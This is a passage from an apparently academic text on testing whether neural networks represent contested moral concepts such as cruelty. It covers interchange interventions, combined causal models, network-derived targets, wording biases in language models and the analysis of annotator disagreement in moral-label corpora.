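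A network's answer that contradicts a firm prediction is wrong on every admissible conception. Questions about two acts can add firm predictions. Suppose we ask of the hens and the taunt, "Is at least one of these acts cruel?" The intent model predicts "yes" because of the taunt, and the outcome model predicts "yes" because of the hens. The answer is therefore firm even though neither act is firmly cruel. If we instead gave each act a degree of cruelty of 0.5, this answer would be only half true.

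Supervaluationism is less convincing as an account of the dispute. It implies that "Keeping hens in battery cages is cruel" is neither true nor false, which both parties deny. Fine calls vagueness "ambiguity on a grand and systematic scale", and his precisifications complete a meaning that speakers share. People with rival conceptions of cruelty do not regard those conceptions as equally good completions. The firm predictions describe what the parties agree on, but they do not show that the disagreement has no correct answer.

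A network also doesn't have to hold either conception to satisfy all the firm predictions. If it counted both the hens and the taunt as cruel, it would pass all eight firm pairs, while the intent and outcome models would each score 75% overall. Such a network may use one conception for some acts and another for the rest.

### Models that change with the input

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a method for networks that seem to compute differently on different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, which it did perfectly. They compared seven causal models, each with one intermediate variable. The variable was one of the three numbers in three models, the sum of two of them in another three, and the sum of all three in the last.

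Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search at every layer. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In between, the causal models that add two of the numbers first had intermediate scores. The one that starts with X + Y scored higher than those that start with the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y. The causal model with only the complete sum scored 100% at every layer, but this is trivial because that model doesn't specify how the network reaches the answer.

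To explain the intermediate scores, the researchers built combined models, which divide the inputs into groups and use a different causal model for each group. For example, a network might add X and Y first if X is at most 3, add Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once if X is larger. For any given input, the variables of the models not in use are empty.

The method chooses the groups from the results of swaps:

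1. For each causal model, swap every pair of inputs in both directions and record whether zero, one or two of the swaps succeed.
2. Rank the inputs by how well their swaps succeed, and add them to a group one at a time as long as the IIA within the group stays above a chosen level.
3. Keep the model with the largest group, remove its inputs, and repeat with the inputs that remain.
4. Assign whatever is left to the trivial model.

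Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs outside the trivial group the strength of the hypothesis. If Δ₀ is the trivial group and X is the set of all inputs, then

$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{|\Delta_0|}{|X|}$$

Strength trades off against accuracy. A researcher can always reach an IIA of 100% by assigning every input to the trivial model, which has a strength of 0. At layer 7 of the addition network, combined models explained more inputs than their components when the required IIA was 90% or higher, but combining them made no difference at 80%.

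The second task was to evaluate 64 logical formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". A network could evaluate the brackets first or move the outer "not" inside them, which turns this formula into "X or not Y". Pîslar and colleagues defined variables for both routes and tested them at layer 10. When they required an IIA of 100%, the single models they compared covered at most about half of the formulas, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required 80%, every model covered all the formulas. These results show that combined models can describe a network more exactly than single ones, but they come from two small tasks in which every variable has an exact definition.

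### A network with two standards

Suppose a network classifies harm to animals by outcome and harm to people by intent. Then C = 1 for the cat, the hens and the taunt, and C = 0 for the plants. The intent model fails whenever the hens are the source, and the outcome model fails whenever the taunt is the source, so each scores 75%. A combined model that uses the outcome conception for animals and the intent conception for people scores 100%.

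However, the model on which either kind of suffering is enough also has the values 1, 1, 1, 0, so it scores 100% too. None of the four acts involves an animal that escapes intended harm or a person who suffers without anyone intending it. Adding one act of each kind separates the models.

| Act | Combined | Intent | Outcome | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Torturing a cat for fun | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
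| 2. Keeping hens in battery cages | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. A taunt its target never hears | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Watering a neighbour's plants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Bait meant to sicken foxes, which no fox eats | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. A well-meant surprise party that distresses the guest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| IIA on acts 1 to 4 | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| IIA on acts 1 to 6 | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

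This version of the combined model has a single variable C, so any act can be the source for any other. Pîslar and colleagues keep a separate variable for each component and measure IIA within each group. With the original four acts, the animal group would contain only the cat and the hens. Both have C = 1, so even a swap that does nothing would pass the test.

Even a perfect score for the combined model does not show that the network switches between two conceptions. It might have a single, more complicated rule, like that of a person who thinks we owe different things to animals and to people. In either case the kind of victim should matter, which the researcher can test with another swap. If one part of the network represents whether the victim is a person, replacing its value for the hens with its value for the taunt should change the verdict on the hens from "cruel" to "not cruel". Under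 the model in which either kind of suffering is enough, the verdict should stay the same.

### One model per annotator

The most fine-grained version of this approach gives each annotator their own variable. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, trained classifiers to predict how individual people label the moral content of tweets. They used 35,108 tweets, most of which had three or four labels from a pool of 23 trained annotators. For each of five moral themes (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), the classifiers predicted whether a given annotator would find the virtue, the corresponding vice, or neither in a tweet.

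All versions started with BERT, which turns a tweet i into a list of 768 numbers, hᵢ. The baseline computed a score for each of the three labels from these numbers and ignored who the annotator was. Ren and colleagues compared it with two versions that had an added layer for the annotators:

$$\text{bias-only:}\quad \ell_{ij}=W h_i+b+B_j \qquad\qquad \text{linear:}\quad \ell_{ij}=W_j z_i+b_j$$

Here ℓᵢⱼ contains the three label scores for tweet i and annotator j. The bias-only version adds three numbers Bⱼ for each annotator, which shift that annotator's label scores by the same amounts on every tweet. The linear version reduces the tweet to 256 numbers, zᵢ, and gives each annotator their own weights Wⱼ for those numbers.

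The researchers tested all three versions on tweets that the classifiers had not seen, labelled by the same annotators as the training tweets. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of actual labels that the classifier finds.

| Theme | No annotator layer | Bias-only | Linear | Gain from no layer to linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
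| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

Much of the variation between annotators is therefore predictable, but some of it may not come from different conceptions. Ren and colleagues replaced the learned biases with a measure of how often each annotator used each label, and the classifier did about as well. They argue that the learned biases contain more than these frequencies because their sizes differ, but this is weak evidence if the predictions are no better.

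The four acts show why a bias cannot represent a conception. Suppose annotator j answers "cruel" when sᵢ + bⱼ is above 0, where sᵢ is the act's score and bⱼ is the annotator's bias. An intent annotator j and an outcome annotator k would need

$$s_{\text{taunt}}+b_j>0>s_{\text{hens}}+b_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{\text{hens}}+b_k>0>s_{\text{taunt}}+b_k$$

so the taunt would have to score both higher and lower than the hens. The linear version has no such difficulty. If the text representation contains intended and actual suffering, one annotator can give weight to the first and another to the second. Its further gain, from 66.8 to 72.8, is thus better evidence that annotators respond differently to the content of a tweet. Some of the gain may have another source, because groups of annotators labelled different collections of tweets, and knowing the annotator can help the classifier guess the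 topic.

The linear version did much worse at predicting a consensus. When Ren and colleagues averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators and compared the result with each tweet's aggregated label, it scored substantially lower than a BERT classifier trained on aggregated labels. The bias-only version did about as well as that classifier. They attribute the linear version's lower score to predictions about tweets unlike any the annotator had labelled. A learned model of an annotator may therefore be unreliable on unfamiliar material.

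Ren and colleagues gave the classifier separate parameters for each annotator and trained them on that person's labels, so exchanging one annotator's parameters for another's changes the predictions by design. These results are therefore not evidence that an ordinary language model contains separate conceptions. The researchers did not test whether BERT has internal variables for anything like intended suffering, and the classifier could predict an annotator's answers without using that person's reasons.

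The individual labels are still useful for testing other networks. A researcher can define a variable Cⱼ for each annotator, compute a separate IIA for each, and report the whole distribution. With the ten annotators in the original example, a network that follows the intent conception would get 100% for five people and 50% for the other five. An annotator does not have to judge every act, because a swap requires their label only for the source. This matters for the tweets, since each annotator labelled only about a seventh of them. But Cⱼ also includes the annotator's slips, so a network can fail a swap because somebody clicked on the wrong label.

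### Choosing the models

The choice of admissible conceptions determines which predictions are firm. Suppose somebody proposes that only people can be treated cruelly. On this view C = 0 for the cat, so the torture of the cat is no longer firmly cruel, and the number of firm pairs falls from 8 to 4. Adding a conception can remove firm predictions but never create them, so a single eccentric view can stop a prediction from being firm even if everyone else accepts it.

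The philosophical theories only partly settle which conceptions are admissible. Fine treats admissibility as a basic, undefined notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that we judge precisifications by their simplicity, conservativeness and fruitfulness, but the intent and outcome conceptions are equally simple, and which is more conservative depends on whose usage we want to conserve. Gallie's exemplar provides a firmer test. If torturing a cat is the exemplar of cruelty, a view on which it is not cruel is not a conception of cruelty. But the result depends on the choice of exemplar, and someone who thinks that only people can be treated cruelly would choose a different one. A researcher can at least publish the list of admissible models before the experiment and show how the firm predictions change when each model is left out.

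Trying many models also makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. If a network has a definite value for each of the four acts, one of the 16 possible assignments must score 100%. Combined models are even more flexible. The intent and outcome conceptions give opposite values to every disputed act, so one of them always matches the network on that act. If the researcher may choose a conception for each act after seeing the results, the combined model will fit any network that gets the agreed acts right. Its fit then provides no more evidence about the network than a test on the agreed acts alone.

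Pîslar and colleagues chose their groups using the same swaps they used to score them, so their figures may overstate how well the groups would work on new inputs. The search was also large. For the addition task, they trained 216 alignments for six causal models at different layers and subspace sizes, and 96 more for two of those models in smaller subspaces.

A safer procedure is to state the grouping as a rule, such as "outcome for animals, intent for people", and test it on new disputed acts. If the network's values for n such acts are unrelated to the rule, as if somebody had tossed a coin for each, the rule matches all of them with probability 1/2ⁿ. For K rules, the probability that at least one matches all n acts is at most

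$$\frac{K}{2^n}$$

With 20 rules, testing each on nine new acts keeps the chance that any of them passes by luck below 5%. Even a rule that passes may not be the only one that fits, because different causal models can describe the same network equally well.

It is also possible that none of the models fits, because the network lacks the concept, because it has a conception that nobody wrote down, or because the search missed the right subspace. A researcher can count the unexplained acts by assigning them to a trivial model, but this does not explain them. Scoring each source separately can be more informative. If every source scores either 0% or 100%, the subspace carries a definite two-valued variable, and the researcher can recover its values by reversing the model's value for each source that scored 0%. The recovered values show which acts the network treats alike, but not what those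 acts have in common.

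## Taking the variable's values from the network itself

A researcher can also begin by asking the network about each act and using the network's answers as the variable's values, rather than recovering those values from failed swaps.

Distributed alignment search trains a subspace to match a high-level model. If that model labels the hens case as cruel and the network does not, the search favours directions that make the network answer as though it did. The subspace then fits the researcher's verdicts better but represents the network's own state less accurately. Similarly, we learn what a child means by "cruel" by listening to how the child uses the word, and we learn less if we keep correcting the child.

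Muratore and Mathis developed Programmable Semantic Interventions to avoid this. They tested the method on multiple-choice questions, addition, facts about cities, and completing a sentence with the right name, but not on moral concepts.

### From a list of answers to a subspace

Before training, the researcher writes down a list of the answers that the variable can produce, one for each of its values, and a rule for how the answer to the base should change in a swap. The network, whose weights stay frozen, supplies the rest:

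1. Run the network on each prompt x and record the probability pᵢ(x) of each listed answer.
2. Add these probabilities to get Z(x), the share of all probability that falls on the listed answers. Divide each probability by Z(x) to get the answer distribution q(x).
3. Pair each base b with a random source s and apply the rule to get a target distribution τ. With the simplest rule, τ is the source's own distribution q(s).
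4. Swap a candidate subspace from source to base, let the network finish its run, and compare the new probabilities with τ.
5. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to reduce the difference, and repeat with other pairs.

In symbols,

$$Z(x)=\sum_i p_i(x),\qquad q_i(x)=\frac{p_i(x)}{Z(x)}$$

and the loss for one pair, where the subscript b←s marks values after the swap, is

$$-\sum_i \tau_i\log p_{i,\,b\leftarrow s}\;=\;H(\tau)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\tau\,\|\,q_{b\leftarrow s}\big)-\log Z_{b\leftarrow s}$$

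H(τ) is the entropy of the target, which training cannot change. The KL term measures how far the new answer distribution is from the target and is zero if they are equal. The last term grows as more probability goes to answers that are not on the list. Muratore and Mathis dropped this last term when locating variables in every task except addition.

In Muratore and Mathis's earlier example, the list of answers is X, C, P and A, in that order. Each label stands for a possible colour of coconuts, and C is brown. If the network gives C a probability of 0.70 and each other label 0.05, then Z = 0.85 and q = (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). If the network is equally confident in the source's fourth option, the target for the coconut question is (0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.82), which favours A. The KL term is about 2.02 if the swap does nothing and 0 if it works perfectly. The method does not use the fact that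 brown is the right answer.

### Results with and without the right answers

On Mueller and colleagues' multiple-choice and addition benchmark tasks, the method's best layer scored at least as high as DAS in ten of twelve comparisons and about one point lower in the other two. These results were partly due to the method having more training data and training steps than DAS. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same budget on one variable, their method scored between 89% and 92%, depending on how it treated Z, and DAS scored 92%. The benchmark runs also used correct answers to discard training prompts that the network answered wrongly and to locate where in the prompt to make the swap. Keeping the prompts that the network answered wrongly lowered the score by 0.9 points in one model and 1.8 in another.

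DAS was better in all six comparisons on facts about cities. On these prompts the network often spread its probability over many answers, and the continent it gave the highest probability was correct only 44% of the time. Targets taken from a network are only as informative as its answers, so the same problem could arise with a network that gives vague answers about cruelty.

Muratore and Mathis ran a better test of the idea on science questions, with the right answers withheld. Gemma-2 2B answered about 80% of the 2,241 training questions correctly. They trained subspaces on four kinds of target and tested them on 589 pairs of new questions. They counted how often the network answered the base question with its own answer to the source question, including on 111 pairs where that answer was wrong.

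| Training target | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, source answered wrongly | KL from the source's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's full distribution | 94.8% | 85.9% | 0.020 |
| Network's top answer and its probability, the rest spread evenly | 95.2% | 84.7% | 0.028 |
| Network's top answer only | 92.9% | 79.3% | 0.117 |
| Right answer | 92.4% | 72.1% | 0.090 |

Training on the right answers made the subspace worse at carrying the network's mistakes. The gap was almost 14 points, but it comes from few pairs and three training runs, and the runs with right answers varied a lot. On the benchmark's own score, which rewards correct answers, training on the right answers did better, with 71.5% against 70.0% for training on the network's distribution.

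These science questions mostly label their options A to D in the same order, so a subspace that carries the answer's position and one that carries its letter would both do well. The questions about coloured objects distinguish the two. On 44 pairs with different labels and positions, the network gave the label found in the base question at the source answer's position 67% of the time, and the source answer's label 9% of the time. The subspace for those questions therefore carries mostly the position.

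The method can also work without a source. Muratore and Mathis trained a second component that takes a requested answer distribution and computes a change inside the subspace. When they requested one particular answer to the questions about coloured objects, the network gave it in 94.8% of cases. With a subspace found by DAS, the rate was 81.7%, and with a random subspace it was 34.2%. For the carry in addition, the method succeeded in only 63.7% of cases, where chance is 50%. They also requested mixtures, such as an even split between two answers. The component brought the network's answer distribution closer to these mixtures than a swap from the best available source did.

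### The hens without the annotators

The following application to cruelty goes beyond the paper. Suppose the listed answers are "yes", "no" and "unclear", and a network gives these probabilities when asked "Is this cruel?"

| Act | yes | no | unclear | Z | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Torturing a cat for fun | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
| 2. Keeping hens in battery cages | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.80 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) |
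| 3. A taunt its target never hears | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.90 | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) |
| 4. Watering a neighbour's plants | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.95 | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) |

The human soft label is 0.5 for both the hens and the taunt, but the network splits its probability between "yes" and "no" for the hens and puts most of it on "unclear" for the taunt. The targets preserve this difference. After a swap from the hens, the network's answer to a base with the question "Is this cruel?" should also be split between "yes" and "no", and a confident "yes" would count as a failure. The targets don't depend on the annotators' verdicts, so they would stay the same even if all ten annotators changed their minds about the hens.

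Taking the values from the network also helps rule out the direction halfway between intended and actual suffering, which passed every test on agreed acts. Ruling it out requires a value for the disputed acts, and the network's own output now provides one. If the network outputs "no" for the hens, a swap from the hens must also produce "no", and a direction that mixes the two kinds of suffering fails that test.

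The rule can also require that a swap leave the answer unchanged. In the city task, swapping the continent must not change the answer to a question about language. Similarly, if the base is a question about whether an act happened outdoors, swapping "cruel" should not change the answer.

### What the list leaves out

The researcher still decides which answers count. Suppose a network asked about the hens gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, "no" 0.05 and "unclear" 0.05, and puts most of the rest on "It depends". Then Z is 0.30, but q is (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), which looks like a fairly confident "yes", so researchers should report Z along with q. The method also can't separate a plain "yes" from "yes, but only slightly", because it requires that no listed answer be the beginning of another.

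Scoring only the listed answers can make a subspace look better than it is. For addition, one subspace scored 71% when Muratore and Mathis compared only the two listed sums, but 46% when the network could write any number.

Putting "unclear" on the list doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked language models which of two patients should get a donated kidney. Even when the models could choose an option such as flipping a coin, they expressed indecision much less often than people did. Fine-tuning on a small set of human decisions made them express it more often. A low probability for "unclear" may therefore reflect how a model learned to answer rather than how settled its judgment is.

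A subspace found with one set of answers does not always work with another. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on multiple-choice questions labelled with capital letters, and these worked perfectly with lowercase letters. When the base question used digits as labels, only 45% to 49% of swaps had the expected effect, although the network answered 95% of such questions correctly. A subspace for "cruel" that works with "yes" and "no" might also fail when the network has to give a rating.

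### The pull of the wording

Language models also favour some answer words whatever the question. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), replacing neutral labels with "yes" and "no" in English questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated several such biases in ten frontier models by varying the verb ("approve" or "oppose"), the order of the answers and their labels. All 23 model configurations showed at least one of these biases. The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, so they matter most for borderline acts.

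Huang describes the pattern with a logistic function σ. Applied to cruelty, let θ be the network's leaning towards "cruel", m the pull of the word "yes", and s a measure of how gradually the answer changes with θ. The probability that the network treats an act as cruel is then

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta+m}{s}\right)\ \text{if "yes" means cruel},\qquad \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta-m}{s}\right)\ \text{if "no" means cruel}$$

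Suppose the network is undecided about the hens, so θ = 0, and has a pull towards "no" with m = −s. It then answers "no" with probability 0.73 both to "Is this cruel?" and to "Is this free of cruelty?" Neither answer distribution shows that it is undecided. For a clearly cruel act with θ = 4s, it answers "yes" to the first question with probability 0.95 and "no" to the second with probability 0.99, so the wording hardly matters.

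This creates a false failure in the swap test. If the source asks whether keeping the hens is cruel, the network treats it as cruel with probability 0.27. The rule would then require the network to answer "no" with probability 0.27 on a base with the reversed question. But a swap that moved the network's leaning perfectly would produce 0.73, because the pull towards "no" comes from the base's question, which the swap does not change.

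The researcher can avoid this by asking the network about the source act in the base's wording and using that answer distribution as the target. Muratore and Mathis's method allows this, since they measured the source's value with a separate question in the city task. The test then doesn't assume that "free of cruelty" is the exact opposite of "cruel", because the network's answers show how it uses each phrase.

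### The choice of acts

A network that outputs "yes" for every act would pass every swap, because its output distribution is already the same for the source and the base. The test needs acts with different values of the variable, and the acts must also differ in any other features that might affect the network's output. If every source with actual suffering also involved an animal, the search could find a direction that represents animals instead of suffering.

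Adding acts takes little work when they don't need labels. In one experiment on coloured objects, Muratore and Mathis's training on random pairs scored 84% with 108 prompts and 91% with 383. Choosing the pairs by hand made little difference by itself. But somebody still has to decide what kinds of acts to describe, and a researcher who has never thought of indifference as cruel may not include a case of it.

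### The network's "cruel" and ours

Programmable Semantic Interventions finds what moves a network's use of a word, which may differ greatly from what people mean by it. Suppose a network calls an act cruel exactly when the description mentions physical pain. It would call a root canal cruel, but not a year of humiliation. A subspace that encoded whether the description mentions pain would pass every swap test, because the targets come from the network's own mistaken answers. This worry is realistic because the features Liga and colleagues located responded mostly to the word "morally".

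Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend giving a network's concept its own name, such as sentiment$_M$ for its version of sentiment, to remind researchers that it probably differs systematically from the human concept. A subspace found using the network's answers about cruelty would then represent cruel$_M$. Hewitt and colleagues assume that the concepts differ, so the size of the difference for cruelty remains to be measured. A language model that learned the word "cruel" from human writing may well agree with people about most acts.

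Measuring the difference is a second step, and it uses the rival conceptions again. For the network in the table, we can average the probabilities it gives to the intent conception's verdicts on the four acts, which gives (0.98 + 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.98)/4, or about 0.63. The outcome conception gets the same average, so the network favours neither.

This step requires knowing what the network's "yes" means, which depends on the question. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies to moral stories from eight models in six languages and compared each opening "yes" or "no" with the full sentence that followed. The two disagreed in 3% of replies to plain questions. For negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", they disagreed in 31% of replies if "yes" is taken to mean "wrong". Plain questions are therefore safer. The researcher can also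 let the network state its judgment freely and have another model classify it. In the same study, two classifying models agreed on 99.3% of such statements.

Taking the values from the network only postpones the dispute about cruelty, but this makes the results easier to interpret. When a researcher trains and scores a subspace with the outcome conception, a low IIA can mean that the search failed or that the network has another conception. With the network's own answers as targets, a low score in the first step is no evidence for or against any conception of cruelty. If the first step succeeds and the second shows a mismatch, the network uses "cruel" differently from the people in the comparison. When somebody proposes a new conception, the researcher only has to repeat the comparison, without training another subspace.

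The second step compares only answers, so the comparison itself doesn't require a subspace. But the swaps show whether one part of the network drives those answers across different wordings, and they let the researcher test the same part on other questions. For example, the researcher can move the cat's value into the question "Should the neighbour be fined for watering the plants?" and see whether cruel$_M$ also affects the network's answers about what people should be punished for.

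## Is disagreement over moral labels error or a difference of view?

A researcher needs people's labels to compare cruel$_M$ with what people mean by "cruel", but the ten annotators in the example are evenly split on the hens and the taunt. How to use those labels depends on why the annotators disagree.

Suppose that keeping the hens is cruel, and that each annotator independently recognises this with probability 0.7. The majority of three annotators is then right 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 92% of the time, so averaging recovers the right value of C more reliably as annotators are added. But if half of all annotators hold the intent conception and half the outcome conception, the average for the hens stays near 0.5 however many people the researcher asks, even though none of them would give that value.

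### What goes into a label

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a kind of measurement, much as psychologists treat test scores. In their framework, annotator i's own view of item j is

$$\mu_{ij}=\mu_j+\delta_{ij}$$

where μⱼ is the value that annotators share and δᵢⱼ is i's stable deviation from it. Three other things affect the label that i gives on a particular occasion: the item's difficulty for everyone, i's general tendencies, such as strictness, and passing influences, such as tiredness. If every δ is zero, each item has one true label and all disagreement is measurement error of some kind.

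In the example, annotators who judge cruelty by intent deviate towards "not cruel" for the hens and towards "cruel" for the taunt. Neither general strictness nor a fixed bias for each annotator can produce this pattern, because either would shift both labels in the same direction.

An annotator can be consistent and still be wrong. Chew and colleagues imagine two annotators who both regard sarcasm as offensive, one of whom regularly fails to notice it. That annotator gives the same label every time, but the label is wrong by their own standard. Inconsistency isn't always a mistake, either. Someone who calls an hour in the corner cruel in March but not in May may be judging a borderline case.

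### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions help to tell stable views from slips, and other additions to the data help with other parts of the problem.

| Data | What a researcher can estimate |
|---|---|
| Several annotators per act | How divided people are about each act |
| The same annotators on many acts | Each person's general tendencies, and who sides with whom |
| Repeated labels by the same person | How much of the division is inconsistency |
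| Annotators' later review of their own labels | Which labels they reject as mistakes |

For yes-or-no labels, repetition gives a simple estimate. Let a be the probability that two different annotators agree, and r the probability that one annotator gives the same answer twice. The share of disagreement that comes from stable differences between people is then

$$\text{stable share}=\frac{r-a}{1-a}$$

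This follows because two answers from different people differ with probability 1 − a, while two answers from the same person differ with probability 1 − r. Only inconsistency can make one person's answers differ, so the remaining disagreement, (1 − a) − (1 − r) = r − a, comes from differences between people.

For the hens, a is about 0.5. If all annotators always follow their conceptions, r = 1 and the stable share is 100%. If they all label by coin toss, r = 0.5 and the stable share is 0%. If each annotator follows their conception four times out of five, r = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and the stable share is only 36%, even though every annotator has a definite conception.

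Some time should pass between the two rounds, because people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them, which makes r too high. A method that avoids a second round is to let annotators mark a case as ambiguous when they label it. In a small validation study in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), at least one annotator flagged the choice of moral theme as ambiguous in 15 cases and the intensity in 33. These flags record doubts that don't show in the labels, but they miss mistakes the annotators didn't notice.

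### Agreement in the moral corpora

Ren and colleagues used 35,108 tweets from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. Chang, Chin and colleagues, members of the team that introduced the corpus, give the same number. But Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, count 33,686 tweets with 128,454 annotations, or about 3.8 per tweet. The difference of 1,422 tweets, about 4% of the corpus, may come from deleted or excluded tweets. It could change a rate of agreement by at most about four percentage points.

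Skorski and Landowska also analysed the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, in which six trained annotators labelled 17,885 comments. They measured agreement with PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). For yes-or-no labels, PABAK is 2a − 1, where a is the proportion of the time that annotators agree, so it is 0 if they agree half of the time and 1 if they always agree.

| Moral theme | PABAK, Twitter | PABAK, Reddit |
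|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Fairness | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Loyalty | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Authority | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sanctity | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Any moral content | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The 0.34 means that two annotators agreed about 67% of the time on whether a tweet had any moral content.

PABAK can be high for a rare theme even if the annotators' labels are unrelated. Suppose two people each pick 10% of the comments at random and label them "fairness". They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the comments, which gives a PABAK of 0.64, the same as the Reddit figure for fairness. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled among the comments. For the two random annotators, alpha would be about 0.

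*MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) reports alpha for moral labels on images. Twelve annotators checked 200 images in four batches, three people per batch, and the researchers later excluded one annotator whose answers hardly varied. Alpha was 0.417 for care, 0.397 for purity, 0.293 for loyalty to one's group, 0.217 for authority and 0.184 for fairness. All five values are far below the near-perfect agreement that Liga and colleagues found for pairs written to be clear.

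Condez and colleagues suggest that care is close to a universal concern, while fairness and authority vary more between cultures and ideologies. This is plausible, but the evidence for the ranking is weak. The margins of error are 0.145 for fairness and 0.190 for purity, so the order could easily change in another sample. Fairness had the lowest alpha but also the highest share of images on which annotators reached a consensus, 94.6%. This can happen if most images have nothing to do with fairness and annotators disagree about the few that might.

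### The ceiling on a score

Disagreement limits how well any network can score against individual annotators. Suppose a network gives each act a fixed answer, and we compare it with every annotator's label. The best possible answer for an act is the majority's. If pᵢ is the share of annotators who call act i cruel and there are n acts, the highest possible average is

$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

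For the four acts, the highest average agreement with the annotators that any fixed set of answers can reach is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4, or 75%. A network that follows the intent conception reaches this ceiling, agreeing with five annotators on 100% of the acts and with the other five on 50%. The same limit applies to IIA if the researcher averages it over annotators and all four acts are equally common as sources.

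A published PABAK gives a rough idea of the ceiling for a whole dataset. If K is the PABAK and we treat the annotators as a random sample from a large population, then

$$\frac{1+K}{2}\;\le\;\text{ceiling}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{K}}{2}$$

The lower limit applies if people are unanimous on some items and evenly split on the rest, as with the four acts. The upper limit applies if people split in the same proportion on every item. For the presence of any moral content on Twitter, where K = 0.34, the ceiling is between 67% and 79%. For care, it is between 86% and 92%.

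The highest score a network can get against annotators' labels is the same whether the annotators disagree by mistake or because they hold different views. But if they only make mistakes, a network that matches 75% of the labels may be right about every act, because the other 25% of the labels may be wrong.

### Inferring one true label

To infer labels from annotators who disagree, Skorski and Landowska used a variant of the Dawid–Skene model, which dates from 1979. The model assumes that each text i has exactly one true category zᵢ. It gives each annotator j a set of error rates, where θ(j, k, y) is the probability that j answers y when the true category is k. The researcher estimates these rates together with the true categories, so annotators who usually match the inferred truth get more weight. If category k has frequency πₖ and annotator j gave text i the label yᵢⱼ, then

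$$\Pr(z_i=k)\;\propto\;\pi_k\prod_j \theta(j,k,y_{ij})$$

The product also assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true category is fixed.

On Twitter, annotators on average missed 50% of the tweets that the model counted as expressing care and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. At these error rates, one "yes" multiplies the odds that a tweet expresses care by about 7.2 and one "no" multiplies them by about 0.54, so a single "yes" slightly outweighs three "no" answers.

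Skorski and Landowska conclude that people often overlook moral content. They asked an independent expert to check posts in which language models had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and in most cases the expert sided with the models. This is good evidence that annotators miss moral content. However, some annotators who answered "no" may have had a narrower idea of what counts as expressing care, and one expert's opinion cannot rule that out.

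Applied to rival conceptions of cruelty, the model would treat one side as incompetent. Suppose six annotators hold the intent conception and four hold the outcome conception, and they label a long list of acts in which the four types are equally common. If the truth follows the intent conception, the six are always right and the other four are right half the time, as if tossing coins. The probability of all ten answers for one act is then 1/2 for the act's true category times (1/2)⁴ for the four coin tosses, or 1/32. If the truth follows the outcome conception, the probability is 1/2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1/128.

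Each act therefore favours the intent conception by a factor of four. After 20 acts the factor is about a trillion, and the model gives a probability of almost 1 that keeping the hens is not cruel, though only six of ten annotators think so. With five annotators on each side, both solutions fit equally well.

In this example, a researcher could notice that the assumption of independent errors is false, because the four outcome annotators always agree. Four coin tosses would all match only one time in eight. If supposed errors coincide this often, the annotators probably share something, such as a conception, a shortcut or a misreading of the instructions.

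### What training changes

Trained annotators tend to agree more than crowdworkers, which suggests that some disagreement is error. Skorski and Landowska also analysed passages from news articles labelled by 654 crowdworkers. Agreement on the five moral themes, measured by PABAK, was between 0.33 and 0.44, compared with 0.52 to 0.83 for the trained annotators of tweets and Reddit comments. Differences between the texts may explain part of the gap.

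Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of experience more directly in *The Moralization Corpus*. They collected German passages and labelled those that use a moral value to support a demand, such as an argument that people should stop eating meat because animals suffer. Two annotators with a background in linguistics reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance given how often each annotator answered "yes" and "no", and 1 is perfect agreement.

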